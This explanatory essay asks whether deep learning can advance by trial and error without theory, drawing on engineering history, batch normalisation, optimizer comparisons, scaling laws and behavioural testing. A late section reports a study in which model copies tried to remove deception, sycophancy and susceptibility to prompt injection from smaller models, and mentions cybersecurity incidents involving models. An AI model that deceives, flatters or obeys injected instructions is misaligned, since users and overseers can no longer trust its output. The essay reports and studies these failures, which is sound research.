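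Newton correctly explained why telescope lenses produce colour errors, but he wrongly believed that no combination of lenses could correct them. In the 1730s an English barrister, Chester Moor Hall, combined two kinds of glass so that their colour errors nearly cancelled. Astronomers therefore owed one solution, the reflecting telescope, to Newton's theory, and another to someone who built what Newton had called impossible, much as Dennett would have recommended.

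### Aeroplanes

By 2019 LeCun was saying that aerodynamics "largely" followed the aeroplane, which is more accurate than his original claim. Physicists had written down the equations of fluid motion in the first half of the 19th century, but nobody could solve them for a wing, so Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from published tables of measurements. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they expected from the tables. They built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes in it, because they could not have found out which number was wrong by flying the glider more often. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

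Mathematicians were working on lift in the same years. Wilhelm Kutta published a calculation for a simple wing in 1902, and by 1919, about 15 years after the Wrights first flew, Ludwig Prandtl in Germany had a theory that designers could use for real wings. The Wrights had already found in their tunnel that long, narrow wings were more efficient, and Prandtl could calculate by how much. For a well-shaped wing at a given setting, doubling the ratio of length to width halves the drag that comes from producing lift.

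More wind-tunnel tests would probably have given designers much the same information about slow aircraft, one table at a time. But they had no tests for conditions that no aircraft had reached. In 1935 the German engineer Adolf Busemann used theory to show that swept-back wings would reduce drag at supersonic speeds, 12 years before anyone flew that fast in level flight.

Whether some of LeCun's other examples hold depends on which theory one picks. Radio did come about 50 years before information theory, as he wrote, but it came after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which led Heinrich Hertz to look for radio waves. LeCun also said that the computer came before computer science, although Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, told VentureBeat (2023) that LeCun's comparison fails because engineers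 used to build on natural science they already understood. That is true of radio and partly true of Newcomen, who knew that the atmosphere would push a piston into a vacuum, but it is not true of spectacles.

### Durand and Lesley's propellers

Walter Vincenti, who spent 17 years as an aeronautical research engineer before becoming a historian of technology, agreed with LeCun that practice usually comes before theory. In *What Engineers Know* (Invention & Technology, 1997), he said you have to "look hard" to find a theory that was well worked out before the practice. His best-known case study is of two Stanford engineers, William Durand and Everett Lesley. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they tested 125 model propellers in a small wind tunnel between 1916 and 1926.

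A theory of propellers already existed. Corson, an engineer at the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, traced it to work on ships' propellers by William Rankine in 1865 and William Froude in 1878. Froude's method divides a blade into strips and treats each strip as a small wing. Corson thought it agreed remarkably well with experience, given how simple its assumptions were. But a designer who wanted exact figures had to correct for several effects, such as interference between the blades, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

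Durand and Lesley measured the propellers instead. Durand wrote in *Experimental research on air propellers* (1917) that the aim was to spread the models fairly evenly over the whole range of practical designs. They varied features such as pitch, the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. The first 48 models combined three values of pitch with two values of each of four other features, such as blade width (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48). An engineer could therefore compare two propellers that differed only in blade width to see the effect of width. Vincenti called this method parameter variation.

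Durand and Lesley ran each model propeller at various air speeds and rotation speeds. Its efficiency depended mostly on the ratio V/nD, where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter, because this ratio determines the angle at which the air meets the blades. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second with a 2.5-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second has a ratio of 50/(25 × 2.5), or 0.8. A one-metre model that turns at the same rate in a wind of 20 metres per second also has a ratio of 0.8, so it should be about as efficient. Testing every combination of ten air speeds, ten rotation speeds and ten diameters would have taken 1,000 runs for each shape, but ten runs at different ratios gave nearly the same information.

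The tests showed how performance changed from one propeller shape to the next, which designers needed to know because no single propeller is best for every aircraft. *The Application of Propeller Test Data to Design and Performance Calculations* replotted some of the results so that a designer who knew the flight conditions could read off a suitable pitch and diameter. Painter reports that engineers used the data for many years, and that it became even more valuable once pilots could change a propeller's pitch in flight.

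It would be hard to find a better case for building without a complete theory.

Even so, Durand and Lesley relied on theory to scale their results from model propellers to full-size ones, and they later tested full-size propellers in flight to check it. Theorists also used their tables. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used them to study how a propeller acts on the air, and found that one relationship between speeds was linear over the range that matters in flight.

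### Bridges that went too far

The strongest historical evidence against relying on past success comes from a 1977 study by the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, they examined 143 structural accidents and noticed a pattern in several famous bridge collapses between 1847 and 1970. In each case, engineers had used an accepted type of design with a good record. A factor that had been too small to matter in the early examples became important as the bridges grew, and nobody was watching for it.

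The Dee Bridge in Britain carried trains on cast-iron beams, which wrought-iron ties were supposed to strengthen. Its span of nearly 100 feet was the longest of its type. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski quotes a historian's account that the government inspector disliked the design but more or less admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be fine. The Dee Bridge collapsed in 1847. The ties had actually been squeezing and bending the beams.

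Robert Stephenson, who was responsible for the Dee Bridge, was also planning the Britannia Bridge in Wales, where trains would run through iron tubes with spans of 450 feet. Nobody had built anything like it, so he and two colleagues tested the idea first. They found that the main danger was buckling in the top of the tube, where the load squeezed the thin plates. Vincenti says they had no theory to guide them, yet engineers later used what they learned in cranes, ships and aircraft. Stephenson had no adequate theory for either bridge, but he tested the tubes because he knew they were new, whereas the Dee Bridge looked like a slightly longer version of something familiar.

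The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, is the best-known case. In the 19th century John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and he stiffened his own with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually left the stiffening out. According to Brady, the span at Tacoma Narrows was 72 times its width, and its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that of the George Washington Bridge in New York. In 1940, a few months after the bridge opened, a wind of 42 miles per hour shook it to pieces.

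A lack of theory alone does not explain the collapse. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the bridge, was an expert in calculating how suspension bridges bend under steady loads, and by those calculations it was strong enough. His theory was good, but it did not cover a deck moving in the wind. In *Failed Bridges*, reviewed by Happy Pontist (2010), the engineer Joachim Scheer found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Usually, nobody had thought to include the cause of the failure in the calculations.

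Testing has the same weakness. Before the Solferino footbridge opened in Paris in 1999, engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations. The bridge still swayed on opening day, and the authorities closed it. Petroski explains that people push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their steps, and that designers had ignored this force because it had never mattered. Once the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

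### The cases nobody lists

LeCun chose his examples from inventions that worked and were eventually explained. To estimate how often this happens, one would also need to count the things people tinkered with for years without success, most of which have been forgotten. Alchemy itself belongs among those failures. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* defends it as a useful forerunner of chemistry, but also points out that it promised far more than it delivered. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and they did not learn from their failures that it was impossible by chemical means. Physicists explained why in the 20th century. Chemical reactions do not change an atom's nucleus, which determines whether the atom is lead or gold.

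The bridge study has the opposite bias, because it started from accidents. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, its main span was nearly twice as long as any before it, and it is still standing. Sibly and Walker noticed that the famous collapses they studied came about 30 years apart, but offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski speculated that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, might fail around 2000. None did, and he counted the swaying footbridges in Paris and London instead. The 30-year pattern isn't good evidence when researchers have that much freedom to choose what counts as a failure.

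Telescopes were in use for about three years before anyone had a theory of how they worked, and steam engines for more than a century, so these cases give researchers little basis for predicting how long a theory of deep learning will take.

Propellers are also much simpler than trained networks. Durand and Lesley could describe a blade with a few numbers, and small changes in shape usually made small changes in performance, so designers could safely estimate the values in between. Testing every combination of 20 training settings, with only two values for each, would require training 2^20 networks, or just over a million. Changing one setting at a time requires far fewer training runs, but it can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. Durand and Lesley also chose the shape of every blade they tested, whereas AI developers choose the training settings and the training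 process determines the weights. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his company did not build ChatGPT itself: "what we build is a process which builds the thing."

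## Training experiments and what they teach

AI developers can train two networks that differ in a single respect, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and compare the results. Bridge builders can rarely build a second bridge to make such a comparison. An experiment that removes a component or replaces it with something simpler is called an ablation, after the surgical term for cutting something out.

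Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, studied the trick that Recht admitted he did not understand. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, with and without batch normalisation. They also tried both versions with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the photographs to the training examples. The networks classified these shares of new photographs correctly:

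| | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 80% | 83% |
| Altered copies added | 88% | 92% |

Batch normalisation therefore helped this network by three or four points, depending on the rest of the training recipe. That dependence can be much stronger. If two components each prevent the same fault, removing either one changes nothing, so a developer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make training collapse. Santurkar and colleagues left out ResNets, a popular design in which values can skip layers, because ResNets seem to bring several of the same benefits as batch normalisation and would have confused the comparison.

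Two training runs of the same recipe start from different random weights, so they produce different networks with slightly different scores. A small gap between single runs of two different recipes may therefore be due to chance. If developers repeat an ablation often enough, they can establish that performance depends on a component, but they still won't know how the component helps.

### Why batch normalisation works

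Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples. For each unit in a layer, batch normalisation takes the values that the unit produces across the batch and puts them on a standard scale:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the values in the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. γ and β are two extra weights, which let the network undo the rescaling if that would reduce the loss. Suppose a unit produces the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so they become roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer raises all four values by 10, the rescaled values stay the same.

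In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy of Google introduced the method and explained why it should help. The weights in earlier layers change at every step of training, so each later layer must keep adjusting to inputs whose average and spread are drifting. They called this drift internal covariate shift and designed the method to reduce it. When they added it to a leading image classifier, the new version matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

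Training experiments gave excellent evidence that batch normalisation worked, but weak evidence that covariate shift was the reason. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) credits Lipton and Steinhardt with pointing out that nobody had rigorously shown this explanation was correct. Similarly, people who once believed that malaria came from bad night air shut their windows, which probably did some good because it also kept out mosquitoes. They could have tested their explanation by opening the windows and covering them with netting, which lets in air but not insects.

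Santurkar and colleagues kept batch normalisation but added random noise straight after it, with a different average and spread at every training step. This brought back the drift, making the inputs to each layer even less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without, although the benefit should have disappeared if the inventors were right. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all. So drift can do harm, but batch normalisation does not seem to help by preventing it.

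A defender of the original explanation could reply that the average and spread of the inputs are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a measure closer to the idea of a layer having to readjust. At each step, they calculated the slope used to update a layer's weights, then updated all the earlier layers and calculated the slope again. If earlier layers disrupt later ones, the two slopes should differ, and batch normalisation should bring them closer together. The difference was about the same with batch normalisation as without it, and sometimes larger.

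Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a different choice of weights. A step downhill works well only if the slope stays roughly the same for the length of the step. With batch normalisation, the slope changed far less over each step, in places nearly 100 times less, especially early in training. This lets developers take larger steps without overshooting. They also found that several other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well, although these let the inputs drift more than no rescaling at all.

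The new explanation has had trouble too. In the one-weight network with input 2 and correct answer 6, the slope of the loss changes by 8 for every unit w moves, so the loss has a curvature of 8. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.6, so w approaches 3. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies the distance by −1, and w jumps between 1 and 5 forever. At any higher rate, the jumps grow. In general, training of this simple kind becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

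*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) applied Santurkar and colleagues' measure of smoothness to networks with and without batch normalisation, using the whole training set at every step. In both, the measure started near zero, jumped to 2 divided by the learning rate and stayed there. The paper concludes that, at least for training of this kind, batch normalisation cannot be said to make the loss less sharply curved. Developers normally use small batches, as Santurkar and colleagues did in their experiments on photographs, so smoothing may still be part of why batch normalisation helps. Other researchers have looked for the benefit in how batch normalisation separates the length of a set of weights from its direction, which lets training adjust the two independently.

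By 2018, developers were using batch normalisation in most networks by default, and they didn't need to know why it worked to benefit from it. But the noise experiment was much more informative than another comparison of scores would have been, because its result contradicted what Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation predicted. Santurkar and colleagues could design the experiment only because Ioffe and Szegedy had already proposed a cause, though probably the wrong one.

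### Comparisons that favour the new method

Most developers of language models use AdamW, a learning rule that adjusts the size of each weight's step according to its recent slopes. Developers rarely use the simplest rule, which moves every weight by the same fixed multiple of its slope. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that they train a network 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but hardly any developers of large models had adopted one by 2025.

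In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers over AdamW came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many of the earlier studies had run AdamW with settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of a network with about 100 million weights by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. So a researcher who carefully tuned a new optimizer and compared it with AdamW on the original recipe might report that it was twice as fast, even if it was no better.

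They therefore tuned 11 rules, including AdamW, with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one example, a longer warm-up period lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and smaller batches lowered it to 3.263. After tuning, none of the other rules was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times as the networks grew to 1.2 billion weights. These results make the claims of double speed hard to believe. They don't establish what happens in the largest networks, because changing settings one at a time can miss a better combination and 1.2 billion weights is small by commercial standards.

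Even similar training rules can need very different settings. One setting, weight decay, steadily pulls the weights towards zero. AdamW worked best with a value of about 0.1, and a related rule called Lion with about 0.6. If both rules had identical settings, the networks would differ in only one respect, but the comparison would mostly show which rule those settings suited. Researchers who want to know which rule is better have to compare each at its best, which means changing several things at once and doing a lot of tuning.

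Even careful researchers can make misleading comparisons. The inventors of a rule called Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate before comparing the two rules. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, and according to Wen and colleagues this made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on networks of under half a billion weights. Other comparisons stopped training too early. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and during this stage the loss curves of two rules can cross, sometimes more than once, so the rule that is ahead halfway may finish behind.

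All of this was known before 2025, but researchers had evidently not changed their habits much. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that unequal tuning could account for most of the speed-ups claimed at the time, and Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that a well-tuned AdamW was still competitive.

Nguyen says a result can be reproducible in two ways. Repeating the experiment can give similar numbers, and varying the set-up can lead to the same conclusion. AI research does better at the first than at the second. For example, Semenov and colleagues compared many of the same rules as Wen and colleagues in the same year. Semenov's group found that a rule called Mars beat one called Muon, while Wen's group found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the difference comes largely from batch size. Their hardware is efficient only with large batches, whereas Semenov's group seem to have used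 a few chips that suit small ones. Small batches give noisier slopes, and Mars includes a method for averaging out noise. If this is right, both rankings could be correct, each for its own range of conditions, and researchers learned more about the two rules from the disagreement than they would have from either ranking alone.

### Scaling laws

Nobody can afford to train a large language model hundreds of times to find the best settings. Developers train many small networks instead, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they want. A common formula for this curve, known as a scaling law, is

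L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, or word fragments. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

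In an example with constants invented to keep the arithmetic simple, E is 1.7, A is 400, B is 1,000, and both exponents are 1/3. The cube root of a billion is 1,000, so a network with a billion weights has a network penalty of 400/1,000 = 0.4. The cube root of 8 billion is 2,000, so training the network on 8 billion tokens gives a text penalty of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The predicted loss is 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.6.

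Doubling the text multiplies the text penalty by 2^(−b), which here is about 0.79, whatever the starting amount. The penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.40, and the loss from 2.6 to about 2.50. Another doubling lowers the loss only to about 2.41. Even with unlimited text, this network's loss could not fall below 2.1, because more text does not reduce the network penalty. For a developer, the formula may be most useful for estimating how much more text would help before anyone pays for the training run.

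Developers can also use the formula to divide a computing budget between network size and text. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, because every token has to pass through the whole network. With a fixed budget, doubling the network means halving the text. The loss is lowest when the two effects balance, at a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The best network size is therefore proportional to C^(b/(a+b)), where C is the budget, and the best amount of text is proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). If the exponents are equal, developers with 1,000 times the budget should use about 32 times as many weights and 32 times as much text. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.4, they should use 100 times as many weights but only 10 times as much text.

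A modest error in the exponents can therefore lead a developer to spend a training budget badly. Tuning can cause such an error. Suppose she tunes her small networks carefully and uses the same settings for her large ones, which need different settings. The large networks do worse than they could, so size seems to help less than it does, and she fits too low a value of a. Counterintuitively, the formula then assigns more of any extra budget to size, because a lower a means that the network penalty shrinks more slowly as networks grow. According to Nguyen, scaling laws have been controversial and researchers are still revising their exact form.

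A widely used rule of thumb, from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is to train a network on about 20 tokens for every weight. Researchers call this ratio the Chinchilla optimum. By this rule, a network with 1.2 billion weights needs 24 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues trained their network of this size on up to eight times as many, about 193 billion, because developers often go well beyond the optimum. The rule is meant to give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a developer who expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller network for longer because it is cheaper to run.

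Wen and colleagues also used scaling laws to measure speed. They fitted a curve for AdamW at each network size and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match another rule's loss. In the invented example, AdamW needs 64 billion tokens to bring the loss down to 2.35. A rule that reached the same loss with 50 billion tokens would count as 64/50, or 1.28, times as fast.

### Whether a lower loss means better performance

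Few people use a chatbot to predict text. Developers care about the loss mainly because it is easy to measure and because they expect networks with a lower loss to do better at useful tasks.

Wen and colleagues found support for this in their smaller networks. As the loss fell, scores rose on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. The connection was less clear at 1.2 billion weights. The training rules Muon and NAdamW reached a lower loss than AdamW, but AdamW had the highest average score across ten benchmarks, at 67.15%, compared with 66.98% for Muon and 66.70% for NAdamW.

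Those gaps are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that AdamW makes better networks. They suggest that the loss is a reliable guide when differences are large, and that a small improvement in loss may not help a user. A scaling law also predicts just one number for the whole network, so a developer who knows that the loss will fall from 2.6 to 2.5 doesn't know whether the network will learn long division.

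### A law or a summary

Researchers in mathematics and physics have tried to derive scaling laws from deeper principles, but developers don't need a derivation to use them. Someone who has only the fitted curve may understand something, or may just have summarised a list of results.

In Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues' *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran argues that people already have some understanding of deep learning. He says practitioners have strong and often successful intuitions about what will happen when they change a network. If they understood nothing, they would have no idea what to expect when they added one more weight. He compares the present state of knowledge to Boyle's law, which was not exactly correct and had no physical justification until much later, but still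 captured something real and helped people reach better theories.

Boyle's law says that if you halve the volume of a gas at constant temperature, its pressure doubles. It is a good comparison, partly because of where it fails. If you compress steam far enough at 100 °C, it starts turning into water, and the pressure stops rising even as you keep compressing it. Boyle's law doesn't predict this. Physicists could explain it only once they thought of gases as molecules that take up space and attract one another.

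Andrew Gordon Wilson, another researcher in the collection, puts more weight on explanation. Before Einstein, physicists had the Lorentz transformations, equations that Wilson describes as experimental correction factors. Einstein kept the equations in special relativity and explained what they meant, and scientists regard his theory as a much greater achievement. Wilson also suggests that engineers could probably train a network to correct satellite navigation for the effect of gravity on clocks. The navigation would work, but without general relativity the engineers would miss everything else that the theory lets people work out.

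Scaling laws give developers much of the first of the four abilities, predicting untested cases. Wen and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale. They fitted formulas for the best training settings to results from 12 combinations of network size and amount of text, with no network larger than about half a billion weights. They then used the formulas to choose AdamW's settings for a network of 1.2 billion weights, and checked the choice with a full search. The predicted settings, which a list of past results could not have supplied, gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that the search found.

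The formulas are less useful for judging how far their predictions can be trusted. Muon beat AdamW at every size Wen and colleagues tested, up to 1.2 billion weights, but their fitted curves predict that it will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the standard ratio of text to weights. They didn't train a network that large, and the curves can't show whether something changes between those sizes that would make the prediction wrong.

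### Automated trial and error

Nobody has had the patience to try the strong thesis properly, by testing changes to a network day and night and ignoring theory, but language models can now do something close to it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour from smaller language models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

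Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research and the other copies' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so going from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

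Anthropic reports that the search's best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The highest-scoring method for each behaviour also improved results on a benchmark that the copies had never seen, and selected methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 human researchers had submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the automated methods, because the humans could not revise their ideas and each automated result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

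This strongly supports iteration as a way to change behaviour as intended. It is less clear how much anyone learned about why the methods worked. Before each training run, the copy had to write a short paper explaining its reasoning, and it could not change the paper afterwards. The paper for the best method against deception proposes pairs of training examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The method scored well, but this does not confirm the reasoning, just as faster training did not confirm Ioffe and Szegedy's. To test the reasoning, someone would have to train the model without the pairs and see whether it started contradicting true statements.

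As the search went on, the methods became more complicated and their scores rose. But when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score mostly disappeared or even reversed. A winning method may therefore contain parts that do nothing, as can the products of evolution, a process Jacob described as tinkering.

Chen and colleagues did run some ablations. For sycophancy, they repeated the search with certain techniques forbidden. When the copies could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, even in a version where they could create any examples. In another version they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a copy of itself gives to each possible next word. This raised the figure to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when the copies could use anything.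 So for this problem, how the model learned from its examples seems to have mattered much more than which examples it saw. This finding is useful, and the original search for the highest score had not produced it, but it rests on a single run of each version with one small model.

Another set of ablations shows that a single run can prove little. The researchers removed parts of the copies' working environment and recorded the best score after 150 methods. The score was 23.3% with the full environment and 17.1% without the forum where copies shared results, which suggests that sharing helped. But it rose to 29.4% when the copies had no internet access and only a stored review of earlier research. Losing the internet probably didn't make them better researchers. Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same version could change the score by more than the gaps between versions, and they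 treat the ranking as only suggestive.

The search also gave little indication of where a fix would fail. When the researchers gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Using several benchmarks at once largely solved this problem, but Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well a method will carry over before running the experiment.

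The check for side effects had a similar problem. The small models' scores for following precise instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each method passed because the fall was within the margin of error. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 attempts. The true odds are less extreme, because the ten cases used the same test questions and some used the same model. Even so, the methods probably did make the models worse at following precise instructions, and the check was too imprecise to detect it.

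Developers can also fix a problem in the models they sell without being able to explain it fully. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the behaviour. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its production models over time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments caused this decline and gives some evidence, but it still calls the explanation a hypothesis.

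## Testing behaviour from the outside

A developer who cannot explain why a network behaves well can still check whether it does, by giving it tasks and counting the failures. Anyone with access to the network can do this without seeing its weights, so test results are usually the easiest evidence to get. How much the developer can conclude from them depends partly on simple arithmetic and partly on choices she makes before the test begins.

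### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in some unknown fraction p of conversations. A tester holds n conversations with it, each chosen independently, and all of them go well. The chance of one good conversation is 1 − p, so the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

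(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 100 clean tests the formula gives a limit of 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%. If people use the chatbot a billion times, a failure rate of 0.1% still means a million failures. The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but the tester can't tell from her results.

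The limit falls only as fast as the number of tests rises, so to bring a million possible failures down to a thousand, she would need three million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. She also can't just correct that failure and rerun the same tests. The network would probably pass, but only because she had adjusted it to pass them.

### Tests that resemble use

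The calculation assumes that testers draw their cases from the same population as users do. If the cook had boiled 3,000 perfect eggs at the seaside, he could have correctly concluded that he would spoil fewer than one in a thousand there, but he would have learned nothing about boiling eggs at the mountain hotel. The cases also have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one question may be worth little more than a single test. And some users will look for requests that make a chatbot misbehave, so a random sample of ordinary conversations cannot represent what they will ask.

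*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the questions, and that testers can't predict the size of the difference from one format alone. Multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how safe a model will be when people use it as an agent to carry out tasks in many steps. The paper recommends that developers test a model in every setup they expect people to use.

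Sometimes testers know exactly how a system will be used but don't have enough time to test it. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) looked for ways around this problem, such as extrapolating from how quickly engineers have been removing faults, calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts, or arguing that the engineers followed good practice. They found that each method has limits, and that combining them helps, but not enough to reach the levels that the most critical systems require. IEC 61508, an international safety standard,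 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also notes how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about complex software in general, most of which at the time consisted of programs that people had written and could read. Trained networks are harder to assess in at least one respect, because nobody can yet divide a large network into parts and say how reliable each one is. But few uses of AI need the reliability of an airliner. If one unpleasant recipe in a thousand is acceptable from a chatbot that suggests recipes, 3,000 tests without a failure are probably enough.

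### A machine made of stored answers

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass without any intelligence. Its programmers list everything a judge could type first and write a sensible reply to each remark. Then they list everything the judge could type next, write replies to those, and continue until they have covered every possible hour-long conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply.

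Block supposed that the programmers modelled their replies on a particular person, Aunt Bubbles. The machine would then do as well in the test as she would, but Block's verdict, quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, was that "it has the intelligence of a juke-box". Nobody could build such a machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go in 1,000^20, or 10^60, different ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

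Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He accepted that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but thought this was because of how it uses language rather than its inner workings.

Whoever is right about intelligence, the example shows that two systems can answer every question on a test identically for different reasons. A smaller version is easy to build. One program adds numbers, and another looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They agree on every sum in the table, but only the program that adds can work out 100 + 1. A tester who suspects that one program uses a table will know to try a number above 99. Otherwise, she might never do so. Similarly, Block's machine can't reply after the first hour, and no one-hour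 test could reveal this.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

If a program passes an arithmetic test by looking up the answers, the score is correct but the name of the test is misleading. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. They developed the idea for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

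Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to benchmarks for language models. They separate the phenomenon researchers want to measure, the task they set and the metric they use to score it. In the popular benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of word problems for schoolchildren, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one.

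A model could fail a GSM8K problem because it misread the question or multiplied wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. It could also succeed because it had seen the problem in its training data. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, so some models had probably seen the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They worry more about people treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

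One review narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then read. Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only about 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-life tasks.

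Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. This matters even for an otherwise perfect benchmark. If a model answers 80 out of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the margin of error is about eight points either way. A rival that scores 84 may therefore be no better, though many readers would take it for the new leader.

The review suggests that researchers often build a test first and give little thought to what it measures. It doesn't prove that half of all benchmarks are invalid, since a benchmark can work well even if its creators never explained why. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference.

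### An audit of a coding benchmark

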